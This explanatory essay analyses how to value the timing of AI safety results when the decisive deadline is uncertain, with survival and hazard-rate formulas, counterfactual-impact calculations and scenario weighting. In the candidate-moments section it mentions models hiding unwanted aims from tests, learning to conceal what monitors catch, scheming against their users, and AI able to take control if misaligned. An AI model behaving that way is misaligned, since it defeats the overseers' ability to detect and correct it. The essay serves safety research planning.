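# How to value early AI safety results when no one knows which moment will be decisive

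## Which moments could decide whether a safety result counts?

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its results include ways of training a model so that it does not acquire unwanted aims, tests that expose such aims, monitors that watch a model at work, and rules that a legislature could enact. Even a sound result does no good if it arrives too late for anyone to apply it. Researchers and their funders therefore have to choose what to work on, and how fast, without knowing the deadline or which event will set it.

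Suppose a team is developing a method that changes what a particular model learns during training, so they must finish it before the training run ends. If the run ends in June and the method is ready in August, it can't help that model, though it may help a later one. The end of the run is the method's *decisive moment*, the point after which a safety result can no longer change the outcome it was meant to change. A *candidate moment* is an event that may turn out to be the decisive moment.

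Two results for the same model can have different decisive moments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for handling advanced AI, describes two lines of defence against a model with bad aims. The first is training measures, and the second is monitoring and limits on access. The second line keeps working after training ends, so a monitor that isn't ready by the June date can still help.

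The closest idea in earlier writing is the "point of no return". Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* defines it as the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks it could come when a dangerous system is deployed, when its training ends, or years before that, and that people are more likely to lose influence gradually than in a single day. A decisive moment differs in that it applies to a single safety result rather than to AI risk as a whole.

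### Five candidates

One decisive moment could be when a model becomes able to hide unwanted aims from its developers' tests. Before then, developers would need training methods that remove bad behaviour without merely hiding it, and tests that still work on an uncooperative model. Afterwards, they could no longer tell from ordinary tests whether a training method had worked. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, the system may learn to conceal what the monitor catches.

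It is hard to tell whether this candidate moment has arrived, because a model with no bad aims and a model that hides them well would pass the same tests. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that its Opus 4.6 probably could not carry out significant subtle sabotage without it often becoming obvious, according to a passage a reader quotes in the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). That judgement is now dated, because METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has since learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A training method that was ready only in November came too late to be used on any of the three.

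**The automation of most AI research** could be one such moment. Once AI systems produce new models faster than people can study them, there may never be time for a safety method that needs a year of careful trials. Shah and colleagues expect that such an acceleration would leave very little calendar time to notice and fix problems. They therefore favour measures that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods, and they concede that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time. Developers would also need to have a way to supervise research that people no longer do themselves before the acceleration begins.

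This has not happened yet, but it is closer than it was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with internal data and interviews, estimates that the company is progressing at roughly twice its earlier pace. It also concludes that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

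One such moment is the arrival of **a model able to take control if misaligned**, meaning if its aims conflict with those of the people who run it. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses this threshold for his own planning. He wants most plans to pay off before AI reaches it, because the upheaval would disrupt whatever matures later. By then there must be either good evidence that the model is not misaligned or safeguards strong enough to hold it if it is. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of what such evidence might look like in the form of a "safety case", a clear and checkable argument that ideally bounds the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages, so work on it has to start well before the threshold.

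The published assessments are only indirect evidence about this candidate, because they deal with the dangers of automated research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it. By November, METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but those models are older than the newest ones inside the company.

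**The handing of safety research to AI systems.** Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the full version, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. The requirements are demanding:

- The systems must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them.
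- They must do good work on confusing, open-ended problems where nobody can easily check the answer.
- Developers need tests for these qualities.
- The systems need a head start over rival projects and other outside threats. The essay tentatively guesses that a month or so would usually do, if the hand-over begins from good conditions.

The essay mostly assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately, because a model that hides its aims could make the other tests misleading. The candidate moments therefore depend on each other. If such a model comes first, much of the preparation for a hand-over loses its value.

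People have not yet handed this work over to AI. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems (Fortune, 2026). In November, its safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for the company's two latest models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Their colleagues in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, said they worked out ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Human effort on safety is still growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts 77% more documented workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January.

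**Setting laws or industry standards.** A test or threshold is most useful while people are still drafting the rules, because a later one has to wait for a revision. Shah and colleagues want wider agreement on standards so that competition does not push developers to cut corners on safety. Drafters first need something they can measure, and little is available. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. He also notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. If a law took effect at "twice the previous pace", whether Anthropic had reached that threshold would depend on the method chosen.

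In the United States, the matter is largely open. OpenAI argues that AI laboratories should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. ETV Bharat reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. Legislatures can also amend laws after passing them, so this window may narrow without ever closing.

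Other events could belong on the list. Kokotajlo brainstorms nine routes to a point of no return, including AI persuasion tools that ruin public reasoning, a powerful project whose leaders dismiss the risk, and "unknown unknowns".

### A candidate can pass unnoticed

Ord compares advanced AI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers on the ground can clearly see that they will walk into it, but as they climb, the haze thickens gradually and they cannot agree on when they entered.

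Something like this may already have happened with automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold the company set itself for such research. An early warning is not itself a decisive moment, but the episode shows how poor the available measurements are. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate, so that they no longer registered further gains. Outsiders have even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

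The moment when AI systems become able to take control is hard to identify, partly because the concept is unclear. Kokotajlo distinguishes "trust handoff", when AI systems could take over if they tried, from "decision handoff", when they actually make the important decisions. He illustrates the difference with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he co-wrote. In it, AI systems pass the point of no return around September 2027, but executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders for several months, and the systems obey. The scenario is not evidence that events will happen this way, but it is coherent, and nobody in it notices when the systems pass that point.

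One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubts that trust handoff is an event at all. The commenter argues that a company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, yet nobody would say that the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them on a particular date. The commenter also doubts that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing over trust. Kokotajlo accepts part of the criticism and asks for better terms. The objection matters less for the timing of research than it might seem, because the relevant date is when a particular result stops being usable, and that can be fairly sharp even where the larger change is gradual. But the objection does mean that someone planning research in late 2026 has to allow some probability that a candidate moment has already passed.

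### Which event, and when

It is easy to confuse uncertainty about which event will be decisive with uncertainty about when each event will happen. Ord describes the level of AI he has in mind by listing three markers in one sentence: AI that could take over if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A reader of *Broad Timelines* objects that these are distinct events, that the first might come years after the other two, and that a careful forecaster would have three separate but dependent probability distributions. Another reader replies that the gap could not be long, because AI capable of the other two would soon improve itself far beyond human level.

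Evidence about when a moment will come may not help identify which moment will be decisive. For example, METR's measurements help estimate when AI research will be automated, but they do not help anyone judge whether automation, or something before or after it, will make a given safety result useless.

To get from candidates to a deadline one also needs a rule for combining them, and there are three worth distinguishing.

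Under the **one-decides rule**, exactly one candidate moment is decisive, and nobody knows which. The other moments don't affect whether the result counts.

Under the **earliest-closes rule**, the window closes permanently at whichever candidate moment comes first. Kokotajlo's main proposal for the "crucial period" in AI development works the same way, since he ends the period at the first major potential point of no return.

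Under the **shared-weight rule**, each candidate moment settles part of the outcome, so a late result misses only the parts already settled. Kokotajlo also mentions a version of this, in which the crucial period is the aggregate of the periods before each of these moments.

From here on, we assume the one-decides rule unless we say otherwise, because it is the simplest to calculate with and keeps the two uncertainties separate.

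A running example will serve for the calculations. Its numbers are illustrative and forecast nothing. There are three candidates, with dates counted in months from now:

| Candidate | Month in which it falls | Probability that it is the decisive moment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.3 |
| B | 30 | 0.4 |
| C | 60 | 0.3 |

The dates of the candidate events are fixed, so the only uncertainty is which event will be decisive. The *survival chance*, S(t), is the probability that the decisive moment has not yet come by month t. It is 1 before month 12, 0.7 from month 12 until month 30, 0.3 from month 30 until month 60, and 0 from month 60 on. A result that arrives in the same month as a candidate event counts as too late for that event.

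A result that arrives at month 24 has missed A. Under the one-decides rule, it is still in time if B or C is decisive, which has probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Under the earliest-closes rule, it is worthless whatever the probabilities, because the deadline was A, at month 12. If 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are instead the shares of the outcome that A, B and C settle, the result keeps 70% of its value under the shared-weight rule. It keeps the same share on average under the one-decides rule, but with a 30% chance of losing all its value and a 70% chance of losing none, rather than a certain loss of 30%.

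Because the window closes when the first candidate moment arrives, the chance that it is still open on a given date depends on whether the candidates tend to arrive together. Suppose each of three candidates has a 20% chance of having arrived by month 24. If they are independent, the chance that the window is still open is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If they always arrive together, it is 80%. The real candidates are probably somewhere between these two cases, because advances in the same models would bring several of them closer at once.

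In this example, *robust work* helps whichever candidate moment proves decisive, provided it is ready in time. If it arrives at month 24 and A was the decisive moment, it does not help. A dependable way to read a model's aims might come close to being robust, since it would expose a model that hides them, inform a decision to hand over research, and give lawmakers something to require. *Specific work* helps only if one particular candidate proves decisive. A draft clause for a statute, for instance, helps only if the decisive moment is when the law is fixed.

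## What is one month of earlier arrival worth when the deadline is uncertain?

Let v stand for the value of a safety result that is ready before its decisive moment, and suppose that a late result has no value at all. A result that arrives in month t is in time with probability S(t), so its expected value is

v × S(t)

This is the *survival formula*. If the result arrives a month sooner, its expected value rises from v × S(t) to v × S(t − 1). The gain is v × [S(t − 1) − S(t)], which is v times the probability that the decisive moment falls in the month saved. Arriving sooner makes no difference if the decisive moment comes before that month, because the result is late either way, or after it, because the result is in time either way.

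When dates vary continuously, the same reasoning gives the premium on early arrival:

premium = v × f(t)

Here f(t) is the *probability density* of the decisive moment at t, the probability per month that the moment occurs close to t. On a graph of S(t), it is how steeply the curve falls at t. In the formula, v is the same whichever candidate proves decisive, though work may achieve more in some scenarios than in others.

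Computer scientists use the same arithmetic for programs that must act before an unknown deadline. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), use the example of a mail sorter that must read a postcode before the next letter arrives. The program runs several procedures in turn and acts on the best answer it has when the deadline comes. The expected contribution of each further procedure is its improvement in quality multiplied by the chance that it finishes before the deadline.

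In one of their examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next ten seconds. The first procedure takes two seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2. The deadline has a 0.8 chance of falling later than that, so the procedure contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The next takes five more seconds and raises the quality to 0.5, a gain of 0.3 with a 0.3 chance of arriving in time, which contributes 0.09. The last would finish after fourteen seconds, too late for any possible deadline, so it contributes nothing. The total is 0.25. A safety team can value a series of partial results in the same way, as long as it releases each result as soon as that result is ready.

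That proviso matters because the mail sorter gets a warning when its deadline arrives and can still give its best answer. Russell and Subramanian set aside the case without a warning, which they compare to polishing a paper at the risk of being "scooped". Safety researchers may well be in that position, since a moment that might be decisive can pass unnoticed, and an unreleased draft would then be worthless.

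In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies the survival formula to writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. This discount changes his choice only if a faster project is worth at least 80% of the book's original value. Since a person's best option is often several times better than the next, he guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best after the discount about half the time.

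Ord's forecast puts about 10% of the probability before year three and another 10% between years three and five, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a month towards the end of the period. Finishing the book a month sooner would therefore gain only about 0.4% of its full value, so the 20% loss is a poor guide to how much he should hurry.

### Density and hazard rate

The density is the chance, as seen from today, that the decisive moment comes in a given future month. The *hazard rate* is the chance that it comes in that month if it has not come before. The hazard rate equals the density divided by the survival chance: h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

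The density and the hazard rate can change differently over time. Suppose the decisive moment is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 60 months (all the numbers here are illustrative). The density is then about 1.7% a month, so a month saved is worth the same whether the result is due in month 10 or month 50. But the hazard rate rises to 8.3% a month by month 48, because all the remaining probability has to fit into the last twelve months. If the hazard rate is instead a steady 2% a month, a month saved is worth 2% of v for a result due now but only 1.2% for one due in 24 months, because the deadline may well have passed by then.

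Someone planning a project today and choosing between arrival dates needs the density. The hazard rate is more useful to a team that has a finished result and could spend another month improving it. If the hazard rate is 2% a month, the extra month is worthwhile if it raises the result's value by 3%, since 1.03 × 0.98 is slightly more than 1, but not if it raises the value by only 1%. The team should release the result once its monthly improvement falls to about the hazard rate. This assumes the team knows that the decisive moment has not already come.

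The same logic applies to contests. In *Tournaments with a Standard*, Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) study players who must reach a minimum standard to win a prize, where performance is effort plus a random element. In the simplest case, every player who passes gets the same prize. A little more effort then helps only players who would otherwise have fallen just short, so the organiser gets the most effort by setting the standard where performances are most common. Similarly, a month saved is worth most when a result is due near the deadline's most likely date. A team that is almost certain to be early or almost certain to be late gains little by hurrying.

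### The running example

In the running example, a result due in month 33 arrives too late for A and B, so its expected value is 0.3v, from the 0.3 probability that C is decisive. If the team delivers it six months earlier, in month 27, it is also in time for B in month 30, and its expected value rises by 0.4v to 0.7v. Moving it from month 27 to month 21 adds nothing, because no candidate falls between those dates.

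Exact dates make this pattern look sharper than it would be in practice. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to fall at any point up to six months before or after its listed date. B's probability of 0.4 is then spread evenly over months 24 to 36, which is about 0.033 a month. Moving the result from month 33 to month 27 gains six months of that probability, or 0.2. Moving it from month 27 to month 21 gains 0.1, because only the three months from 24 to 27 carry any probability.

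The two moves together now gain 0.3 instead of 0.4. The difference of 0.1 is the chance that B is decisive and falls after month 33, when even the slower result would have been in time. Spreading out the possible dates therefore lowers the value of arriving a month earlier near B and raises it for some months further away, so the effect depends on when the result is due.

All these figures use the one-decides rule. Under the earliest-closes rule, the window has already closed at A, so neither move gains anything when the dates are exact.

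### If others would have reached the result later

The survival formula gives a team credit for the whole value of a result, as if nobody else would ever produce it. Suppose the team reaches the result at t1 and others would have reached it at a later date, t2. The team's contribution is then

v × [S(t1) − S(t2)]

A team's contribution is v times the probability that the decisive moment falls between the date it finishes and the date others would have finished. In the running example with exact dates, a team that finishes in month 21 contributes 0.4v if others would have finished in month 33, and nothing if they would have finished in month 27. If nobody else would have finished by month 60, it contributes the full 0.7v.

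When t2 is uncertain, the team should average S(t2) over the possible dates. Suppose others are equally likely to finish in month 27 or month 33. The contribution is 0 if they finish in month 27 and 0.4v if they finish in month 33, so it averages 0.2v. Using the average date, month 30, would give 0.4v, twice the correct value. This method assumes that the others' progress is independent of the deadline, which is wrong if the same advances in AI speed up their work and bring the deadline forward.

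In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt values research mainly by comparing it with making the same discovery later. In his main model, a solved problem yields benefits every year, so solving it a year sooner always gains a year of benefits. He mentions an exception, a cipher that someone needs to break to read a single message. A safety result with a decisive moment is more like the cipher, because a two-year head start helps only if the decisive moment falls within those two years.

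Cotton-Barratt also counts the resources that others no longer have to spend on the problem. A team that finishes a few months before its rivals can therefore do some good even if nothing decisive happens in those months, as long as the rivals learn of the result and turn to something else.

The discovery of oxygen shows how different this measure is from a discovery's fame. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a post on the Progress Forum, notes that Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772 and Priestley did so independently in 1774. Without Scheele, the discovery would have come about two years later. One reader objects that a second group's work isn't wasted, because that group understands the discovery and can use it sooner. This could matter for safety too, because a method that two laboratories have each worked out may spread faster than one only its inventors understand.

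A similar argument in AI safety concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's developers, as writing that over time it became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". A comment under Christiano's post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, adds that if people had not adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder alternatives worked just as well. So t2 should be the date when others would have had something that does the same job, even if it is a different method.

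*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treats this style of reasoning as dangerous when people use it to excuse work that makes AI more capable, by claiming that the work hardly matters if others would soon have done it anyway. The gap formula doesn't support that claim, because the probability that the decisive moment falls within even a short gap can be high. The formula also assumes that the project doesn't change when the decisive moment comes. If a project brings both a safety result and the decisive moment forward by a month, the result is no more likely to be in time.

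### Results that need time to mature

So far, a result has had its full value as soon as it arrives. In practice, other researchers need time to reproduce it, find where it fails and build it into their tools. Its value then depends on the lead time L, the number of months between its arrival and the decisive moment. A simple curve for this is

v × [1 − exp(−L/12)]

On this curve, a result has 8% of its full value after one month, 63% after a year and 86% after two years. The twelve-month scale is illustrative. Russell and Subramanian use a curve of the same shape for the accuracy of their mail sorter, though their curve rises with how long the program runs before it produces an answer.

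Saving a month now adds a month of lead time in every scenario where the result arrives in time. The premium is therefore the expected slope of the curve, which is the average of v × exp(−L/12) / 12 across all scenarios, counting those where the result is late as zero. A result that arrives just before the decisive moment adds almost nothing, because it has had no time to mature.

In the running example, a result due in month 33 can help only if C is decisive. It then has 27 months of lead time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.89, or 0.27v. If it arrives in month 27, it also beats B, but by only three months, and the total is 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.37v. In month 21, the total is 0.50v. The gains compare as follows, as shares of v:

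| Arrival moves | Exact dates, full value at once | Blurred dates, full value at once | Exact dates, maturing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From month 33 to 27 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| From month 27 to 21 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

When a result's value grows after it arrives, the second move is worth slightly more than the first, because the six months that added nothing under the simple formula now give the result time to become useful before B. A team whose method needs a long period of testing by others therefore still has reason to finish sooner, even when it already expects to beat the next candidate moment.

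Some delays are closer to a fixed wait. A developer may need six months to add a finished method to its training system, and the method has no effect until then. If the delay is d months, the expected value is v × S(t + d) and the premium is v × f(t + d).

If the dates are exact and there is a six-month delay before results are used, a result finished in month 27 comes into use in month 33, too late for B. Finishing in month 27 instead of month 33 no longer gains anything, but finishing in month 21 instead of month 27 gains 0.4v. Cutting a month from the delay is worth the same as cutting a month from the research.

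Such a delay is easy to count twice. Ord's five years for a book already include finding a publisher, waiting for publication and a year or more for readers to take it up, so his calculation needs no further delay. The maturing curve can also represent adoption, since it is equivalent to a random wait that averages twelve months. A planner who uses it that way should add a constant only for a delay other than adoption.

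### When a month saved is a month gained

The premium applies to the date the whole result is ready. Suppose a team building a monitor spends four months designing a test and then six months running experiments. Meanwhile, some of its members spend five months writing software. Once both the experiments and the software are finished, an outside audit takes three months, so the project takes thirteen months.

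If the team writes the software a month faster, the project still takes thirteen months, because the audit can't start until the experiments are done. Finishing the experiments a month faster cuts the project to twelve months. Speeding up the experiments can save at most five months, because beyond that the software would delay the audit. Engineers call the chain of steps that sets the finishing date the *critical path*.

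Teams rarely know in advance how long each step will take. Suppose there is a 30% chance that late software will hold up the audit by at least a month. Saving a month on the software then brings the finish forward by about 0.3 months on average, so it is worth about 30% of the premium.

Cotton-Barratt assumes in his model that if a field spends R a year, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years. On that assumption, an extra $1 million in a field that spends $2 million a month saves half a month. With B's blurred density of 0.033 a month, that is worth about 1.7% of v. But the money saves no time if it goes to work that isn't holding up the solution, and it may not be able to shorten the step that is.

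Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. AI experiments have a similar limit, since some computations must wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one requires something like faster chips. Better tools can also loosen the limit. For instance, an accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers run tests in parallel that they now run one after another.

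Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this property "serial depth" and compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey can be built only after the one below. He sees it as a reason to start some research early, but it is the reason he is least sure of. The business examples he knows of suggest a head start of a couple of years at most, and early work may turn out to address the wrong problem. But where nobody can shorten the critical path, a team can finish sooner only by starting sooner, and it loses the full premium for each month it delays.

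## Should scenarios with an early deadline count for more than their probability?

The premium formula leaves out how much more a month of work can achieve in some scenarios than in others. An extra researcher may matter a great deal on a problem that ten people will study before the deadline, but hardly at all on one that ten thousand will study. *Leverage* is how much a unit of work achieves if a given scenario is the real one. A scenario's probability multiplied by its leverage is its *scenario weight*. If work achieves five times as much in a scenario with a 10% chance as in one with a 50% chance, the two have the same weight.

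Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes the most explicit argument that early scenarios have more leverage, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is or when people will need the solution, and that more people will work on it in future than do now. He concludes that, other things being equal, people should prioritise work on risks that might arrive early. An early deadline leaves less time for others to work on the problem, so each person's contribution is a larger share of the total.

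### Unknown difficulty and diminishing returns

A larger share matters only if extra work has diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt's reason for expecting them comes from the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose a problem gives way once people have spent a certain amount of effort on it, and not before, but nobody knows that amount even to the nearest factor of ten. The required effort is then about as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. If the plausible range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

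ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of effort therefore adds the same chance of success. With an illustrative range of 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, a doubling adds about 10 percentage points, whether it takes the total from 20 to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000. A single extra researcher-year adds 0.14 percentage points if the total is 100, but 0.014 if the total is 1,000. The value of a little more work is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work that people will do before the deadline.

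That total includes future work. A researcher may be one of very few people working on a problem today and still add little, because hundreds of others will study it before anyone needs the answer.

There is some evidence that each doubling of effort produces the same progress. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. This evidence may not carry over to AI safety, because a safety method can look successful and fail later, whereas a proof is easy to recognise.

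A commenter under the same post describes logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", an assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. The commenter's counterexample is the COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for vaccinating billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

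The Global Priorities Project allows for such cases. If a problem has an unpredictable part and a routine part that needs 1,000 units of resources, the first 500 units can't solve it. Similarly, if a safety method needs a long, fixed programme of testing, an early deadline could leave too little time for any extra researcher to help.

*better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a search among lines of inquiry whose promise varies over many orders of magnitude. Progress in such a search can be worse than logarithmic, though the curve looks close to logarithmic over a wide range of effort. The post also argues that the usual explanation for diminishing returns, that people pick the easiest problems first, is largely circular.

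### Two estimates from 2015

Cotton-Barratt compares a "soon" scenario, in which roughly human-level general AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" one, in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Counted from 2015, the boundary is 2035. He uses two models, only one of which assumes that work done today leads other people to do more.

In what can be called the *fixed-work model*, it does not. The value of a unit of work aimed at scenario X is then

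p(X) × n(X) / r(X)

Here p(X) is the scenario's probability, r(X) is the total work before its deadline, and n(X) is how relevant today's work will be. Relevance is usually lower for distant scenarios because we know less about what a distant problem will need, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Leverage is n(X)/r(X), and the whole expression is a scenario weight.

To put numbers in the formula, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates of how the two scenarios compare.

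| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work before the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done by 2015, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the fixed-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. So a unit of work aimed at the soon scenario is about three times as valuable in this model, even though the respondents thought that scenario much less likely.

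The *growing-field model* assumes that work today attracts more people and work tomorrow. If someone raises the total work done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the soon scenario loses its tenfold advantage. Any advantage depends instead on how much work it takes to add 1%, and so on how much people have already done. The respondents' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the soon one. The value of work on the soon scenario relative to the later one is therefore 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable.

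Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He takes them as weak support for doing more work on early scenarios. He is more confident that the value of working on each scenario doesn't differ by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than a typical one in the other.

The inputs can't support a firmer conclusion. In the fixed-work model, multiplying the lowest estimates in the three relevant rows gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Probably no respondent held either combination of views, but Cotton-Barratt notes that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the answer. The respondents held a discussion before giving their probability estimates, but not before giving the others.

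Using a single ratio, r, for total work also hides some uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt points out that the correct quantity is the average of 1/r, not 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose the later problem is equally likely to receive 2 or 18 times as much work as the soon one. The average of r is 10, but the average of 1/r is about 0.28, which corresponds to an advantage of only 3.6. The fixed-work result then drops from 3.3 to about 1.2.

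Slower diminishing returns have a similar effect. If marginal value were inversely proportional to the square root of r instead of to r, ten times as much work would reduce it by a factor of only 3.2, and the two scenarios would be almost equal.

The figures are also out of date. The 2015 respondents thought AI much more likely to arrive after 2035 than before it, whereas Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, and he thinks there is a substantial chance it will come much sooner. In *Broad Timelines*, he also says that there are now many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. If most of the work is now aimed at early scenarios too, the historical ratio of 3 has reversed. In the growing-field model, equal probabilities and twice as much past work on the early scenario would give 0.5, which again favours the later one.

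Cotton-Barratt expected people to neglect early scenarios partly because they dislike looking silly. Even if someone is right to give an event a 1% chance, twenty years spent preparing for it will usually look like a waste if it doesn't happen. That pressure was probably stronger in 2015 than it is among AI safety researchers today.

### When the chance of success is very low

If the 1/r rule is taken literally, work appears more valuable as the deadline gets closer, because r gets smaller, even when there is no time left to do anything useful. The rule was meant only for amounts of effort that might plausibly solve the problem.

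An S-shaped success curve deals with this more naturally. It is flat at the bottom, where a little more effort can't rescue the situation, steep in the middle, and flat at the top, where success is almost certain anyway. On the usual version, the *logistic curve*, extra effort shifts the odds of success by a constant factor. If q is the chance of success, a small shift raises it in proportion to

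q × (1 − q)

At q = 50% this is 0.25, and at q = 5% it is 0.0475. The same improvement in the odds therefore adds only about a fifth as much to the chance of success when that chance is 5% as when it is 50%. It adds equally little at 95%, because there is little left to improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks humanity is very near the bottom of this curve. In a passage quoted in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he writes that doubling the chances of survival "will only take them from 0% to 0%". For someone who shares this view, work may do more good in scenarios that still offer a reasonable chance of survival.

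Which scenarios deserve extra weight depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is overall. According to Delaney's *What timelines to act on*, if catastrophe is unlikely, most of the risk comes from unusually early scenarios, so someone trying to prevent it should focus on them. If catastrophe is very likely, humanity survives mostly in late scenarios, and work aimed at those may achieve more. Delaney tentatively suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived, but calls the exercise very simplistic.

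The S-shaped curve can be combined with diminishing returns by assuming that the odds of success rise as a fixed power of the total work done. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to q × (1 − q) / r, where q is the chance of success and r is the total work. Suppose the chance of success is 5% in the soon scenario and 50% in the later one, which receives ten times as much work. The soon scenario's advantage from receiving less work falls from 10 to 1.9. With the 2015 medians for probability and relevance, the fixed-work result falls from 3.3 to 0.63, so the later scenario has more weight. The two weights are equal when the soon scenario's chance of success is about 8%.

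The running example shows how far these assumptions can move the weights. Suppose a constant number of people work on each candidate moment's problem, and today's work is equally relevant to all three. If nobody worked on the problems before now, the total work on each is proportional to the months available, which are 12 for A, 30 for B and 60 for C. The table gives each candidate's share of the total scenario weight, first with logarithmic returns and no past work, then with logarithmic returns and five years of past work at the same rate on each problem, and finally with an S-shaped curve and no past work. On that curve, the chance of success is 5% for A, 22% for B and 50% for C. All the numbers are illustrative, and the shares are rounded.

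| Candidate | Probability | Logarithmic returns | With five years of past work | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, month 12 | 30% | 58% | 38% | 25% |
| B, month 30 | 40% | 31% | 40% | 48% |
| C, month 60 | 30% | 12% | 23% | 26% |

Past work reduces the advantage of A because it adds the same amount to each total. Sixty months of past work, for example, changes the totals from 12 and 60 months to 72 and 120, which are proportionally much closer. A field that has existed for years so has less reason to favour early scenarios than a new one, unless it is growing quickly. These weights describe the value of the next unit of work, so they aren't enough to decide how to divide a whole budget.

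### What success would be worth

Preventing an AI takeover is more valuable if the people who remain in control then use that control well. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds this consideration. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very likely get there first, and improvements in software would drive very rapid progress. The United States would have made no major public investment in AI safety, and there would be no binding international agreements on such powerful AI.
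- By the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, though China might. Governments and companies would have had years to get used to capable AI, and progress after automation would probably be slower.
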